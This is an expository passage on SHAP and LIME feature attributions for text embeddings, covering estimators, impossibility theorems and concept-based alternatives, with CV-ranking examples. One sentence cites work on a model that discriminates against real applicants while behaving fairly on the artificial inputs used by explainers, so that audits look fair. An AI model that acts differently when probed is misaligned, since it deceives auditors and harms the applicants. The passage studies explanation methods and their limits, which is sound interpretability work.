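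The choice matters most when words occur together. Imagine a filter that outputs 1 if a text contains "Francisco" and 0 if it does not. "San" and "Francisco" always appear together, and a tenth of all texts contain them. For a text with both words, the attributions are:

| Way of representing absence | φ₀ | "San" | "Francisco" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Independent sampling | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
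| Fixed reference without either word | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under conditional expectation, knowing that "San" is present makes "Francisco" certain, so the expected output rises from 0.1 to 1 once either word is known. The two words therefore share the credit, even though the filter never uses "San". Each row is a correct set of Shapley values for its own definition of v(S), so the uniqueness theorem gives no reason to prefer one row over another.

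Researchers disagree about whether conditional or independent sampling is better. Some favor conditional sampling because it uses only inputs that could really occur. A model's output for "San" followed by a random word may be arbitrary, because nothing like it appeared in training, and it seems wrong to base an explanation on such outputs. Conditional attributions also reflect the fact that anyone who sees "San" can predict what the filter will do. Others favor independent sampling because they think an explanation of a model should give no credit to a word that has no effect on its output. Deleting "San" would change nothing, yet conditional sampling gives it an attribution of 0.45.

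Whether conditional or independent sampling is better depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose the word "women's" often appears in CVs next to the name of a women's college, and the ranking model responds only to the college. Conditional sampling still gives "women's" some of the credit. This is informative for an auditor who wants to know what the word signals about an applicant's chances, but misleading for an engineer who wants to find what the model responds to and remove it. Independent sampling is better for the engineer, even though it produces strange inputs.

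Both options are awkward with text. Conditional sampling needs a second model to fill the gaps plausibly, and any errors in that model affect the explanation. Independent sampling fills the gaps with words from other messages, which produces nonsense. A mask token is simpler and needs only one model run per group. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses one in its tests on DistilBERT, a sentiment classifier. TabPFN-3, a model for tables, can instead handle values marked as missing.

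A text that consists mostly of mask tokens is unnatural too, and not necessarily neutral. The embedding model still turns it into a vector, which the classifier scores. If the sentiment model gave the fully masked text 0.4 instead of 0, with its other scores unchanged, SHAP's attributions would be −0.7 for "not" and −0.1 for "good". The attribution for "good" would change sign even though the user's text and its score were the same. A SHAP explanation is therefore incomplete without the baseline and the model's score for it.

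### The cost, and ways to reduce it

An exact calculation for an arbitrary model needs v(S) for every group of units, and M units form 2^M groups. At a tenth of a second per model run, a text of 14 tokens would take 27 minutes and one of 30 tokens more than three years. Nearly all SHAP explanations of text are therefore estimates.

The most direct estimator is permutation sampling, which adds the units one at a time in random orders and averages the change each one makes. This is inefficient because direct sampling methods use each model run to estimate at most two attributions (*PolySHAP*, 2026). Kernel SHAP samples groups, favouring those with large kernel weights, and its regression uses every run to estimate all the attributions. In Lundberg and Lee's experiments with two decision trees, it needed fewer runs than direct sampling to reach a given accuracy.

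Other estimators save time by using what is known about the model. If the model is linear, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_M x_M + b, and one samples independently, the average over groups reduces to a simple formula called Linear SHAP:

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

In a linear model, each attribution is the weight multiplied by the input's deviation from its mean. If a year of retail experience adds 0.02 to an applicant's score and the average applicant has five years, someone with eight years gets an attribution of 0.06. Someone with five years gets zero, even though those years contribute 0.10 to the score. The constant term φ₀ is the mean prediction, as Pelegrina and colleagues define it. Lundberg and Lee instead set φ₀ to the model's intercept b, but then φ₀ and the attributions add up to the output only if the weighted means sum to zero. The formula also applies to the coordinates of an embedding when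 the classifier is linear, but it then scores coordinates, not words.

Deep SHAP uses the structure of a neural network. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal values for the input with those for a reference and passes the differences back from the output to the input. Deep SHAP computes SHAP values for small components of the network and divides each by the deviation of that component's input from its mean. It then multiplies the resulting numbers along each path from output to input and adds the products across paths to get approximate attributions for the whole network. The method is fast, but it combines the components as if the network were linear. Lundberg and Lee list linear components, max pooling and activation functions with a single input as having easy solutions. Attention, which multiplies quantities that depend on different tokens, is not on their list,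 so a transformer needs further approximations.

Partition SHAP, which is part of the SHAP software, reduces the number of groups it has to test by arranging the units in a tree, such as words into phrases and phrases into sentences. It divides the credit between the branches and then within each branch. The results are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. They can differ from the Shapley values that Kernel SHAP estimates.

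### Better estimators since 2025

Much of the recent progress comes from paired sampling, in which the software evaluates each group of units together with its complement, the units left out. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) prove in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that Shapley values depend only on the differences v(S) − v(complement of S). For "not good", the difference is −0.4 between the full text and the empty one, and 0.6 between "good" and "not". The attributions are the two numbers that add up to −0.4 and differ by 0.6.

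This result lets estimators ignore everything else about the model's outputs. It also shows how much a set of attributions leaves out. A model that scored "good" at 0.9 and "not" at 0.3, with the other two scores unchanged, would receive the same explanation as the original.

Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP uses decision trees to find important combinations of units, then fits a regression to the differences alone. Regression MSR (2025) fits a set of decision trees to the sampled outputs and corrects for the remaining error. Leverage SHAP (2025) keeps Kernel SHAP's linear regression but samples groups more efficiently. Rundel and colleagues' ShapleyOG fits a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, and uses that estimate to choose the pair of groups that should be most informative to evaluate next.

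Rundel and colleagues compared these methods on 14-token film reviews, with DistilBERT as the model. The table gives the squared error of the attributions as a percentage of the sum of the squared exact attributions. Each figure is the geometric mean over 30 repetitions.

| Estimator | 256 model runs | 1,024 model runs | 4,096 model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 9.6% | 2.5% | 0.64% |
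| Kernel SHAP | 3.4% | 0.54% | 0.076% |
| Leverage SHAP | 2.4% | 0.26% | 0.033% |
| OddSHAP | 2.5% | 0.28% | 0.016% |
| Regression MSR | 2.2% | 0.18% | 0.011% |
| ShapleyOG | 2.1% | 0.21% | 0.011% |

These percentages are squared errors, so they understate the error in the attributions. Kernel SHAP's 0.54 per cent corresponds to a typical error of about 7 per cent of the attributions' overall size. Kernel SHAP ran without paired sampling, which may explain part of its disadvantage.

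On these short texts, the newer methods improve on Kernel SHAP by a factor of less than two at 256 runs and about seven at 4,096. The difference can be much larger for tables. On a crime dataset with 101 units, Kernel SHAP had an error of 1.6 per cent after 2,048 runs, compared with 0.028 per cent for ShapleyOG. ShapleyOG had the lowest error at every budget when Rundel and colleagues averaged over 14 tasks. In Fumagalli and colleagues' comparison of eight tasks, with about 100 runs per unit, OddSHAP had the best average rank, but Regression MSR was more accurate on DistilBERT. No single method is best for text, and 14 tokens is far shorter than a CV.

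The most accurate method can be slower overall because choosing the groups also takes time. ShapleyOG is between 233 and 1,634 times faster than its predecessor, and its own calculations take less than a minute for up to 1,024 model runs. Rundel and colleagues found that it was more accurate than the other methods in the same total time when each model run took at least a tenth of a second. When each run took a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner. A small embedding model that processes many short texts at once could well run that fast.

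Exact calculation is now practical for some types of model, even with very many units. QuadraSHAP (Mohammadi et al.) works when the model's output is a sum of products with one factor per unit, as in decision trees and some regression models. It replaces the sum over all groups with an integral over one variable. For a survival model with 396,065 features, it computed exact attributions in about five minutes, and approximate ones in 0.36 seconds with a permitted error of one millionth. The embedding models described here are transformers, which do not have this structure, so the method does not apply to them.

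For neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (2026) offers a slower alternative that computes provable upper and lower bounds on the exact values. Its tests used tabular data, and some of these calculations ran out of memory or reached a ten-minute limit. The paper notes that a single run of an ordinary estimator is much quicker but does not show how much the result would vary between runs. A user of Kernel SHAP can measure that variation by repeating the estimate with different random seeds, but each repeat requires a full set of model runs.

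## What theorems say about reading a model's behaviour from attributions

More model runs make an estimated Shapley value more accurate, but users may not be able to learn what they want to know even from an exact value. Someone who reads that "eight years of retail experience" added 0.06 to an applicant's score will probably conclude that a ninth year would add a little more. Several theorems concern such inferences from an attribution to what the model would do if the input changed. Most apply to SHAP, and only some extend to LIME.

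### One attribution, opposite models

Suppose a model's input is a single number, the baseline is 0 or 2 with equal chance, and the input to explain is 1. With only one feature, the SHAP value must equal the output for that input minus the average output over the baseline. For f(z) = z this is 1 − (0 + 2)/2, which is zero. For f(z) = 2 − z it is 1 − (2 + 0)/2, also zero. A model that always outputs 1 gets zero too. The SHAP value here is therefore the same whether raising the input raises the output, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

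Conversely, models that behave identically near the input can have very different attributions. Suppose f(z) = z up to z = 1.5, and the line then bends so that f(2) = c. The SHAP value at z = 1 is 1 − c/2, which is +3 if c is −4 and −4 if c is 10, even though both models rise at the same rate near the input.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such pairs exist at any input if the class of possible models is rich enough. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

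- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where X comes from the baseline. This is SHAP's local accuracy with φ₀ moved to the other side.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, then feature j gets the attribution it would get if f_j were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the model's slope along a path from the baseline to the input. LIME is not complete, because its surrogate does not have to match the model's output, so the theorem does not apply to it.

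Bilodeau and colleagues model the user as running a statistical test. The user wants to know what happens to the output when feature j moves by up to δ from its current value, and uses the attributions to choose between two hypotheses. The rule for choosing may include randomness. A rejected applicant who wants a better result asks whether the output rises or falls. An auditor who suspects that a model uses something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray, asks whether the output stays the same or changes by at least ε.

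Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the model on which the test does worst. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip, which is right with probability 0.5 for each model, already reaches this limit, so no test that relies on the attributions alone is guaranteed to beat guessing. In the two-model example, a user who sees a zero and answers "falls" with probability 0.3 is right with probability 0.3 for f(z) = 2 − z and 0.7 for f(z) = z. These two numbers add up to 1 whatever probability the user picks.

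The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that part of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the model class includes functions that behave in the specified way near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions. As with the bent line above, the proof adjusts the model's output far from the input, where part of the baseline lies. This can give the attribution any value without changing the model's behaviour near the input.

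The theorem doesn't directly cover explanations that score words, because a word is either present or absent, but these explanations have the same ambiguity. For example, a second sentiment model could score "good" at −0.4 and "not" at −1.0, but give "not good" and the empty text the same scores as the earlier model. The SHAP values for "not good" are the same for both models, but deleting "good" raises the earlier model's score by 0.4 and lowers the second's by 0.6.

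### Worst cases and simple models

The theorem is about the worst model in a huge class, while users have one trained model that may be quite ordinary. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a result about averages. They consider the models f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and a is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in a quarter to a half of cases. For example, if n is 2 and the baseline is spread evenly from −1.5 to 1.5, the sign is wrong for 31 per cent of models. These models are much too simple for the theorem to apply to them.

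The theorem also doesn't cover linear models, for which attributions are more useful. A user can recover a feature's weight by dividing its SHAP value by the feature's deviation from its mean. This fails only if the feature equals its mean. In the opening example, f(z) = z and f(z) = 2 − z are both linear, but the input equals the baseline mean of 1, so both models give it a SHAP value of 0.

Many embedding-based decisions end in a linear step, but the mapping from words to embedding coordinates is not linear, so the exception for linear models does not help interpret attributions to words.

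### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight datasets to see whether real training produces well-behaved models. Five datasets were tables of data on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone, and three were image collections. For each dataset they trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed. Average accuracy was between 80 and 100 per cent on the seven classification tasks.

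They explained 20 test inputs per network. To find the true answers, they made 20 copies of the input for each feature, moving that feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction, and ran the network on every copy. For images, they checked a sample of ten pixels. They then predicted "raising this feature raises the output" whenever the feature's attribution exceeded a threshold. For the auditor's question, they predicted "sensitive" when the size of the attribution exceeded a threshold. They tried 40 thresholds and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate.

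SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data can be quite simple, which makes the gradient at one point a better guide to the model's behaviour nearby.

These experiments are evidence against a common way of reading SHAP values, but weaker evidence about how much information the values contain. Even in a linear model, a feature with a positive weight gets a negative SHAP value when it is below its mean, so the sign of the SHAP value is a poor guide to whether increasing the feature will raise or lower the output. A user who corrected for this might have done better on the simpler tables. The theorem is more general, and shows that no way of reading the values is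 guaranteed to work.

LIME's better results are also hard to extend to text. In these tests, LIME drew 100 samples from a narrow normal distribution around the input, which makes its weights similar to slopes. On text, LIME deletes words at random, which doesn't explore a small neighbourhood of the input in the same way.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then running the model on the inputs that would answer it. For the auditor's question, one can sample n values of the feature within the permitted range and report "sensitive" if any of them changes the output by more than ε. Assume that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. This test then has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of

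1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, an output change of 1 per cent and an input change of 5 per cent, the bracket is 0.6, and five runs are enough for a sensitivity of 92 per cent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, such as the ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90 per cent. The impossibility theorem holds even for models that satisfy the assumption about L, so it still applies to SHAP.

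Directly measuring the effect of deleting each word from a CV with 300 distinct words takes 301 model runs, far fewer than the 5,000 that LIME's text software often uses for one explanation. Testing the deletion of every pair of words would take another 44,850. The results are exact, but only for that CV and those deletions.

### What users want from an explanation

Two years before the impossibility theorem, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argued that the Shapley value solves a different problem from the one users have. Its mathematical objections are specific to Shapley values, but Kumar and colleagues think many of their points about users also apply to other explanation methods.

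People who ask for an explanation often want to know how to get a better result. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, so any change in x would lower it. The average score is 0, so this person's SHAP value is +2, which a reader could mistake for a reason to increase x.

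Other people want to know why the model gave one output rather than another. SHAP compares the output with the model's average output, which may not be the alternative they have in mind. There may also be no input that produces that average. Even with a more sensible reference input, a feature's SHAP value will generally differ from the effect of replacing that feature alone.

Shapley values can also fail to show which features matter most. Kumar and colleagues accept that they match intuition when a model is additive and its features are independent, but show that they do not when the model multiplies independent features that each average zero. Unless every feature is known, the expected output is zero, so all features get equal credit. For inputs of 10, 1 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each SHAP value is one third. Yet adding 0.1 to the largest input raises the output by 0.01, while adding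 it to the smallest raises it by 1.

Attributions also depend on which features are included. If a model multiplies features A and B, and both equal 1, each gets an attribution of ½. With conditional expectation as the value function, adding a feature C that is always identical to B changes the attributions to ⅔ for A and ⅙ each for B and C, although the model's output stays the same for every input that can occur. If B is an applicant's gender and C is a harmless-looking item that perfectly reveals it, two fairness audits of the same model will report different attributions if only one includes C.

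Independent sampling would give C no credit here, but the artificial inputs it creates can be exploited to manipulate the explanations. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates when it judges real applicants but behaves fairly on artificial inputs, so its explanations look fair.

### Irrelevant features with credit, relevant ones without

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. An abductive explanation is a set of features that, when fixed at their current values, guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. *Explainability is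 NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) also describes an equivalent test, in which a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values one could change to get a different prediction.

Their small example is the function (x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₃). One could use it to flag urgent messages at the bank's help desk. If a message contains "card", the filter flags it when it also contains "lost". If it doesn't contain "card", the filter flags it when it contains "password". With each word present in half of all messages, independently of the others, the exact Shapley values are:

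| Message | Output | "card" | "lost" | "password" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "card" and "password" but not "lost" | 0 | −¼ | −⅜ | +⅛ |
| Contains all three | 1 | 0 | +⅜ | +⅛ |

In the upper row, the presence of "card" and the absence of "lost" guarantee an output of 0, so "password" is irrelevant, yet it gets an attribution of +⅛. In the lower row, "card" and "lost" together guarantee an output of 1, so "card" is relevant, yet it gets an attribution of zero.

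Huang and Marques-Silva's results are for exact Shapley values, so better estimators would not change them. They did not test LIME, but the same problem can affect it. Fitting a LIME-style surrogate to the eight average outputs behind each row, weighted equally, also gives "password" a coefficient of ⅛ in the upper row and "card" a coefficient of zero in the lower.

To find out how common the problem is, Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 functions of four yes/no features. In 99.7 per cent of them, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero value for at least one input. In 62 per cent, an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one for at least one input, and in 12 per cent a relevant feature got exactly zero. Each function has 16 inputs, so these percentages overstate how often a single prediction is affected. The wrong ranking occurred for about 10 per cent of all inputs, but in decision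 trees trained on six public datasets the share ranged from 3 to 59 per cent. Huang and Marques-Silva later proved, in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), that such functions exist for any number of features above two or three.

Whether the values in the table are wrong depends on accepting this definition of relevance. "Password" does affect the filter when "card" is absent, and SHAP averages over such messages. In the message with all three words, deleting "card" alone would leave the output at 1, because "password" would then keep it there. A user who cares about single deletions could reasonably call zero the right value for "card". The later paper limits its claim to explanations in the form of rules.

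*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a survey by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), gives an example in which the feature that matters gets a Shapley value of zero. A model with two yes/no features outputs 1 whenever the first is 1. If the first is 0, it outputs 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. For the input (1, 1), changing only the first feature raises the output from 1 to 1.5, and changing only the second does nothing. So only the first feature matters, both by the logical definition and by the simplest experiment. Its Shapley value is zero because its two possible contributions, +¼ and −¼, cancel, while the second feature's value is +¼.

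### Proposed repairs

Létoffé and colleagues attribute the flaws to SHAP's value function, v(S), which is defined as an average output, and not to Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) also attributes them solely to that choice of function. Létoffé and colleagues propose value functions based on the logical definition instead. The simplest gives a group of features 1 if fixing them guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. A feature's score is then zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. In the message without "lost", for example, "card" and "lost" get ½ each and "password" gets zero. In the message with all three words, "lost" gets ⅔ and the other two get ⅙ each.

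These corrected scores add up to 1, not to the difference between the output and its average, so they fall outside the impossibility theorem. But they don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output, and calculating them can take a lot of computation. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that even for some restricted logical circuits, deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. For an embedding model, one would have to show that a few words determine the prediction regardless of the rest of the text. With a transformer, it might take nearly the whole text to guarantee anything. Létoffé and colleagues also describe explanations that need to hold only on a sample of the model's behaviour, which are more practical but give a weaker guarantee.

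Switching to another method with similar axioms is less promising. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that the usual axioms, including completeness and linearity, tend to produce similar attributions.

Another approach is to give the user more information along with the attributions. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts from the set of models that a user considers possible after seeing a prediction. An explanation is informative if it reduces the complexity of that set, measured by how well its members can fit random labels. SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. Gradients are informative for differentiable functions only if the slopes and curvature are small. The paper treats LIME as an approximation of the gradient, so its results are also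 relevant to LIME, at least for numeric tabular data and a narrow kernel.

A developer could therefore make an explanation informative by certifying that the model is simple or robust, or that the same explanation holds throughout a region around the input. For the recruiter, the developer might show that "women's" has nearly the same attribution in every version of the CV with a few words changed. That guarantee would support conclusions about similar texts, but not about all applicants.

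Even a faithful ranking of features may change when the model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof relies on equally good models that use the features differently. One model may rely on "women's" and another on the name of a women's college, so a faithful ranking has to differ between them. The result applies to any ranking method, including LIME and SHAP. One of the paper's two families of solutions gains stability by using ensembles of models. That may suit a researcher studying which features are useful in general, but an engineer who has to change one deployed model needs to know which features that model uses.

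## Why attributions do not form an editable basis of an embedding

An engineer who wants to stop a CV-ranking model from using gender could have exact attributions for the model and still not know what to change. The engineer needs an editable basis, which SHAP and LIME do not provide. An editable basis is a set of directions, one per concept, whose weighted sums describe any embedding the model produces. If the set has more directions than the space has dimensions, mathematicians call it a dictionary instead of a basis.

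### Numbers for one text and one score

SHAP and LIME assign scores to units chosen in advance. If the units are words, each word gets a score that does not correspond to a location in embedding space. If the units are embedding coordinates, each score belongs to an axis the model already had, and neither method produces new axes.

Each attribution also concerns a single output, while an embedding has hundreds of coordinates. The output of a linear classifier with weights w changes only when the embedding moves along w. Suppose "women's" moves the embedding a long way, but always at right angles to w. Its SHAP value is then correctly zero, but another classifier using the same embeddings might depend heavily on that movement. In a search over embeddings of length 1, the query's embedding takes the place of w, so the attributions for a CV change with every query, while an edit to the stored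 CV has to work for all queries.

Both methods also build a new explanation for each text. Lundberg and Lee note that the function that maps a list of ones and zeros back to an input is specific to that input. The third entry in the list stands for "card" in "my new card never arrived" and for some other word in the next message. The lists can be matched by word instead of by position, but "card" will still get different numbers in different messages. In a basis, the directions stay fixed and only the amounts vary from text to text.

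### A short word list is not a sparse code

LIME's explanations are sparse in that they list only a few words, but they are not sparse codes of the embedding, which stays as dense as before. Ten word weights are not enough to rebuild the embedding, as they only help approximate one score for texts close to the one being explained.

A sparse code describes the embedding itself. O'Neill and colleagues computed sparse codes for embeddings of scientific abstracts, where each embedding is a list of 1,536 numbers. In one of their settings, the code for an abstract uses 64 of 9,216 directions. Adding those 64 directions in the right amounts, plus a constant vector, approximately restores the embedding. All the abstracts share the same 9,216 directions, so "direction 500" refers to the same thing in every code. By contrast, the tenth word on one text's LIME list does not correspond to the tenth word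 on another's.

### Two descriptions of one embedding

A small example shows what attributions leave open. Imagine embeddings with only two coordinates and three concept directions:

care work = (1, 0)

seniority = (0, 1)

female = (0.6, 0.8)

All three have length 1. "Female" overlaps with both of the others.

One CV expresses care work and female, each with strength 1, so its embedding is (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8). Another CV expresses care work with strength 1.6, seniority with strength 0.8, and nothing about gender, and it has the same embedding.

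Let the score be the sum of the two coordinates, so that the weights are (1, 1), and let each coordinate average zero over the baseline. Linear SHAP then multiplies each coordinate by its weight, which gives attributions of 1.6 and 0.8 for both CVs. "Female" contributes 0.6 + 0.8, or 1.4, to the first CV's score of 2.4, and nothing to the second's. An engineer can't tell from the attributions whether gender accounts for more than half of the score or for none of it. The same is true of any method that uses only the embedding and the weights, because these are identical for the two CVs.

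If we rotate all embeddings clockwise by 45 degrees, the embedding becomes roughly (1.70, −0.57) and the classifier's weights become (1.41, 0). The score is still 2.4, but all of it now comes from the first coordinate.

| How one divides the score of 2.4 | Parts |
|---|---|
| First CV, by concept | care work 1.0, female 1.4 |
| Second CV, by concept | care work 1.6, seniority 0.8 |
| Either CV, by original coordinate | 1.6 and 0.8 |
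| Either CV, by rotated coordinate | 2.4 and 0 |

Rotating the embeddings changes the attributions but not the similarities between embeddings, so a search engine would return the same results in the same order.

Some changes of coordinates need not change an attribution. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists independence from a feature's units and zero point as a desirable property of an attribution method, so that a temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.

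Rescaling a coordinate leaves its linear SHAP attribution unchanged, since doubling the coordinate's values halves its weight. A rotation can change the attributions because it mixes the coordinates into new quantities. This hardly matters for a table of weather data, where temperature is a quantity in its own right and there is no reason to mix it with humidity. It matters for an embedding because nothing marks one set of axes as the right one.

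### What a sparse code adds

A sparse code is learned from many texts rather than one. If many CVs each express only one of the three concepts, in varying strengths, their embeddings lie along three lines through the origin, and a method fitted to all of them can find those lines. A single CV is not enough to identify (0.6, 0.8) as the direction of a concept.

For a CV that mixes concepts, a sparse code also needs a rule for choosing between descriptions, and a common rule is to prefer small coefficients. For (1.6, 0.8), the coefficients add up to 2.0 for care work plus female and 2.4 for care work plus seniority. A description that uses an amount f of "female" has a total of 2.4 − 0.4f, and f can't exceed 1 unless the seniority coefficient is negative, so the rule selects care work plus female.

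That is right for the first CV but wrong for the second, where the code would include a gender that the text never expressed. The preference for small codes is an assumption about how concepts combine, and it can't be confirmed from the embedding. Limiting the number of active directions, as O'Neill and colleagues do, would not settle this case either, because both descriptions use two.

Such ambiguity can't arise if a code has few enough active directions. The limit depends on the dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one is a weighted sum of the others. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states that a code with m active directions is unique if the spark is greater than 2m. In the example the spark is 3, so only codes with a single active direction are sure to be unique. The spark can be higher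 in larger spaces. By a standard bound, it is at least 1 + 1/μ, where μ is the largest overlap between two directions. With overlaps of at most 0.04, about the smallest possible for 10,000 directions in 512 dimensions, codes with up to 12 active directions would be unique.

This guarantee assumes that the right directions are already known, and learning them from data brings further difficulties. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no unsupervised method that only tries to reconstruct the data can reliably separate them without extra assumptions. Suppose every care worker in the training CVs is a woman, with both concepts equally strong. A single direction along (1.6, 0.8) then describes all of them. For the CV above, its coefficient is 1.79, which is preferred to the correct description's 2.0 because it is lower. Shi and colleagues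 add that the dictionary size has to be set without knowing the true number of features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether sparse autoencoders learn the same features when only the random seed changes. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. Autoencoders that penalise the size of the coefficients were more stable than those that fix the number of active latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. They studied internal activations of language models, so the 30 per cent figure may not hold for finished text embeddings.

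*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an autoencoder as identifiable if independent trainings on unlimited data yield approximately the same directions and codes, apart from order and sign. An engineer can measure agreement between runs on real data, but agreement doesn't prove that the directions are correct, since every run might merge "care work" and "female" in the same way.

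### Making concepts the units

An alternative is to score concepts such as "female" instead of words or coordinates. *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues, 2020) scores concepts in images. An encoder turns an image into a few concept values, and a decoder turns such values back into an image. To represent an absent concept, the software takes its value from another image, decodes the mixture and runs the model on the result. The Shapley formula then uses the model's outputs to calculate each concept's contribution.

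De Mijolla and colleagues tested this on pictures of simple shapes with five known properties: shape, scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. The model counted white pixels in the top half of the picture. Its overall Shapley values were high for vertical position and scale and low for the other three, as they should be. On handwritten digits, the encoder separated the properties less cleanly and mixed stroke thickness with the size of the hole in the digit. They accept that this can slightly corrupt the explanation, which is "only as good as the chosen semantic representation".

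A decoder is often hard to obtain, so in *Latent SHAP*, Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022) use only a one-way mapping from inputs to concepts. For photographs of faces, they trained a separate network to recognise 39 attributes, such as smiling or wearing earrings. SHAP requires the model's output for combinations of attributes that no available photograph has. Latent SHAP estimates this output as a weighted average of the outputs for sample images, giving more weight to images whose attributes are closer to the combination.

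In a synthetic test with eight inputs, Bitton and colleagues compared their attributions with those from ordinary SHAP run through an exact inverse mapping. With 200 background examples, the average cosine similarity between the two sets was 0.93, and noise in the mapping lowered it. The evidence from faces is weaker. For one photograph, "high cheekbones" was the seventh most important attribute with 50 background images but dropped out of the top nine with 150. Averaged over many photographs, the attributions matched the correlations between each attribute and the label the model had learned to predict. But an attribute could show this match only because it is correlated with something else that the model uses.

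For text, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *Beyond Attribution*, use one language model to name the concepts in a review and another to rewrite the review so that chosen concepts are present or absent. They then apply LIME or Kernel SHAP as usual. The rewriting model, DeepSeek-V3, met the requirements in 94.7 to 98.1 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. On two of the four text datasets, GPT-4o both named the concepts and judged the rewrites, which makes those figures less independent. Using concepts as the units of explanation improved fidelity by an average of 56.8 per cent across four explanation methods and several kinds of model.

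A recruiter could learn a good deal from an attribution for "female" computed from rewritten CVs, because it would cover first names and pronouns as well as the word "women's". But the concept came from a language model, and the explanation still contains no direction in the embedding space. An engineer could find a candidate direction by subtracting the embedding of each rewritten CV from that of the original and averaging the differences. This calculation would use the pairs of CVs and would not need the attributions.

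A method that scores "concepts" may still be scoring words. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) defines concepts as content words with many connections in ConceptNet, a database of word relations. These may be better words to score, and the method scores them by removing them or replacing them with neutral words or antonyms.

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to what the engineer needs, because it applies Shapley values to directions inside a network. A discovery algorithm first finds the directions, and the Shapley formula then divides a completeness score among them. This score is the accuracy recoverable from the directions alone, divided by the model's own accuracy, after subtracting chance level from both.

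However, different sets of directions can be equally complete. In the two-coordinate example, any two of the three concepts determine the embedding, so the pair care work and seniority gets the same completeness score as the pair care work and female. (This ignores a threshold that Yeh and colleagues apply to weak concepts.) The discovery algorithm chooses between such sets using additional terms, which favour directions that differ from one another and lie close to a coherent group of examples. Yeh and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a fully unsupervised method can't find meaningful dimensions without such built-in preferences.

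### A vector for every word

If one number per word is too little, one can explain all 768 coordinates of the embedding, which gives each word 768 attributions. This requires no extra model runs, because each run on an altered text returns the whole embedding.

*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) extends the Shapley axioms to models with several outputs and proves that the only rule satisfying them is to apply the ordinary formula to each output separately. Any method that lets one output's attributions depend on another output therefore breaks an axiom. Under this rule, each input unit has a vector of SHAP attributions, and these vectors add up to the model's output minus its average over the baseline.

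Word attributions can be vectors in embedding space. Each vector is an average of differences between embeddings, so rotating the embeddings rotates the vector in the same way. The dot product of a word's vector with a linear classifier's weights gives the word's SHAP value for that classifier, so one calculation of the vectors is enough for every linear classifier.

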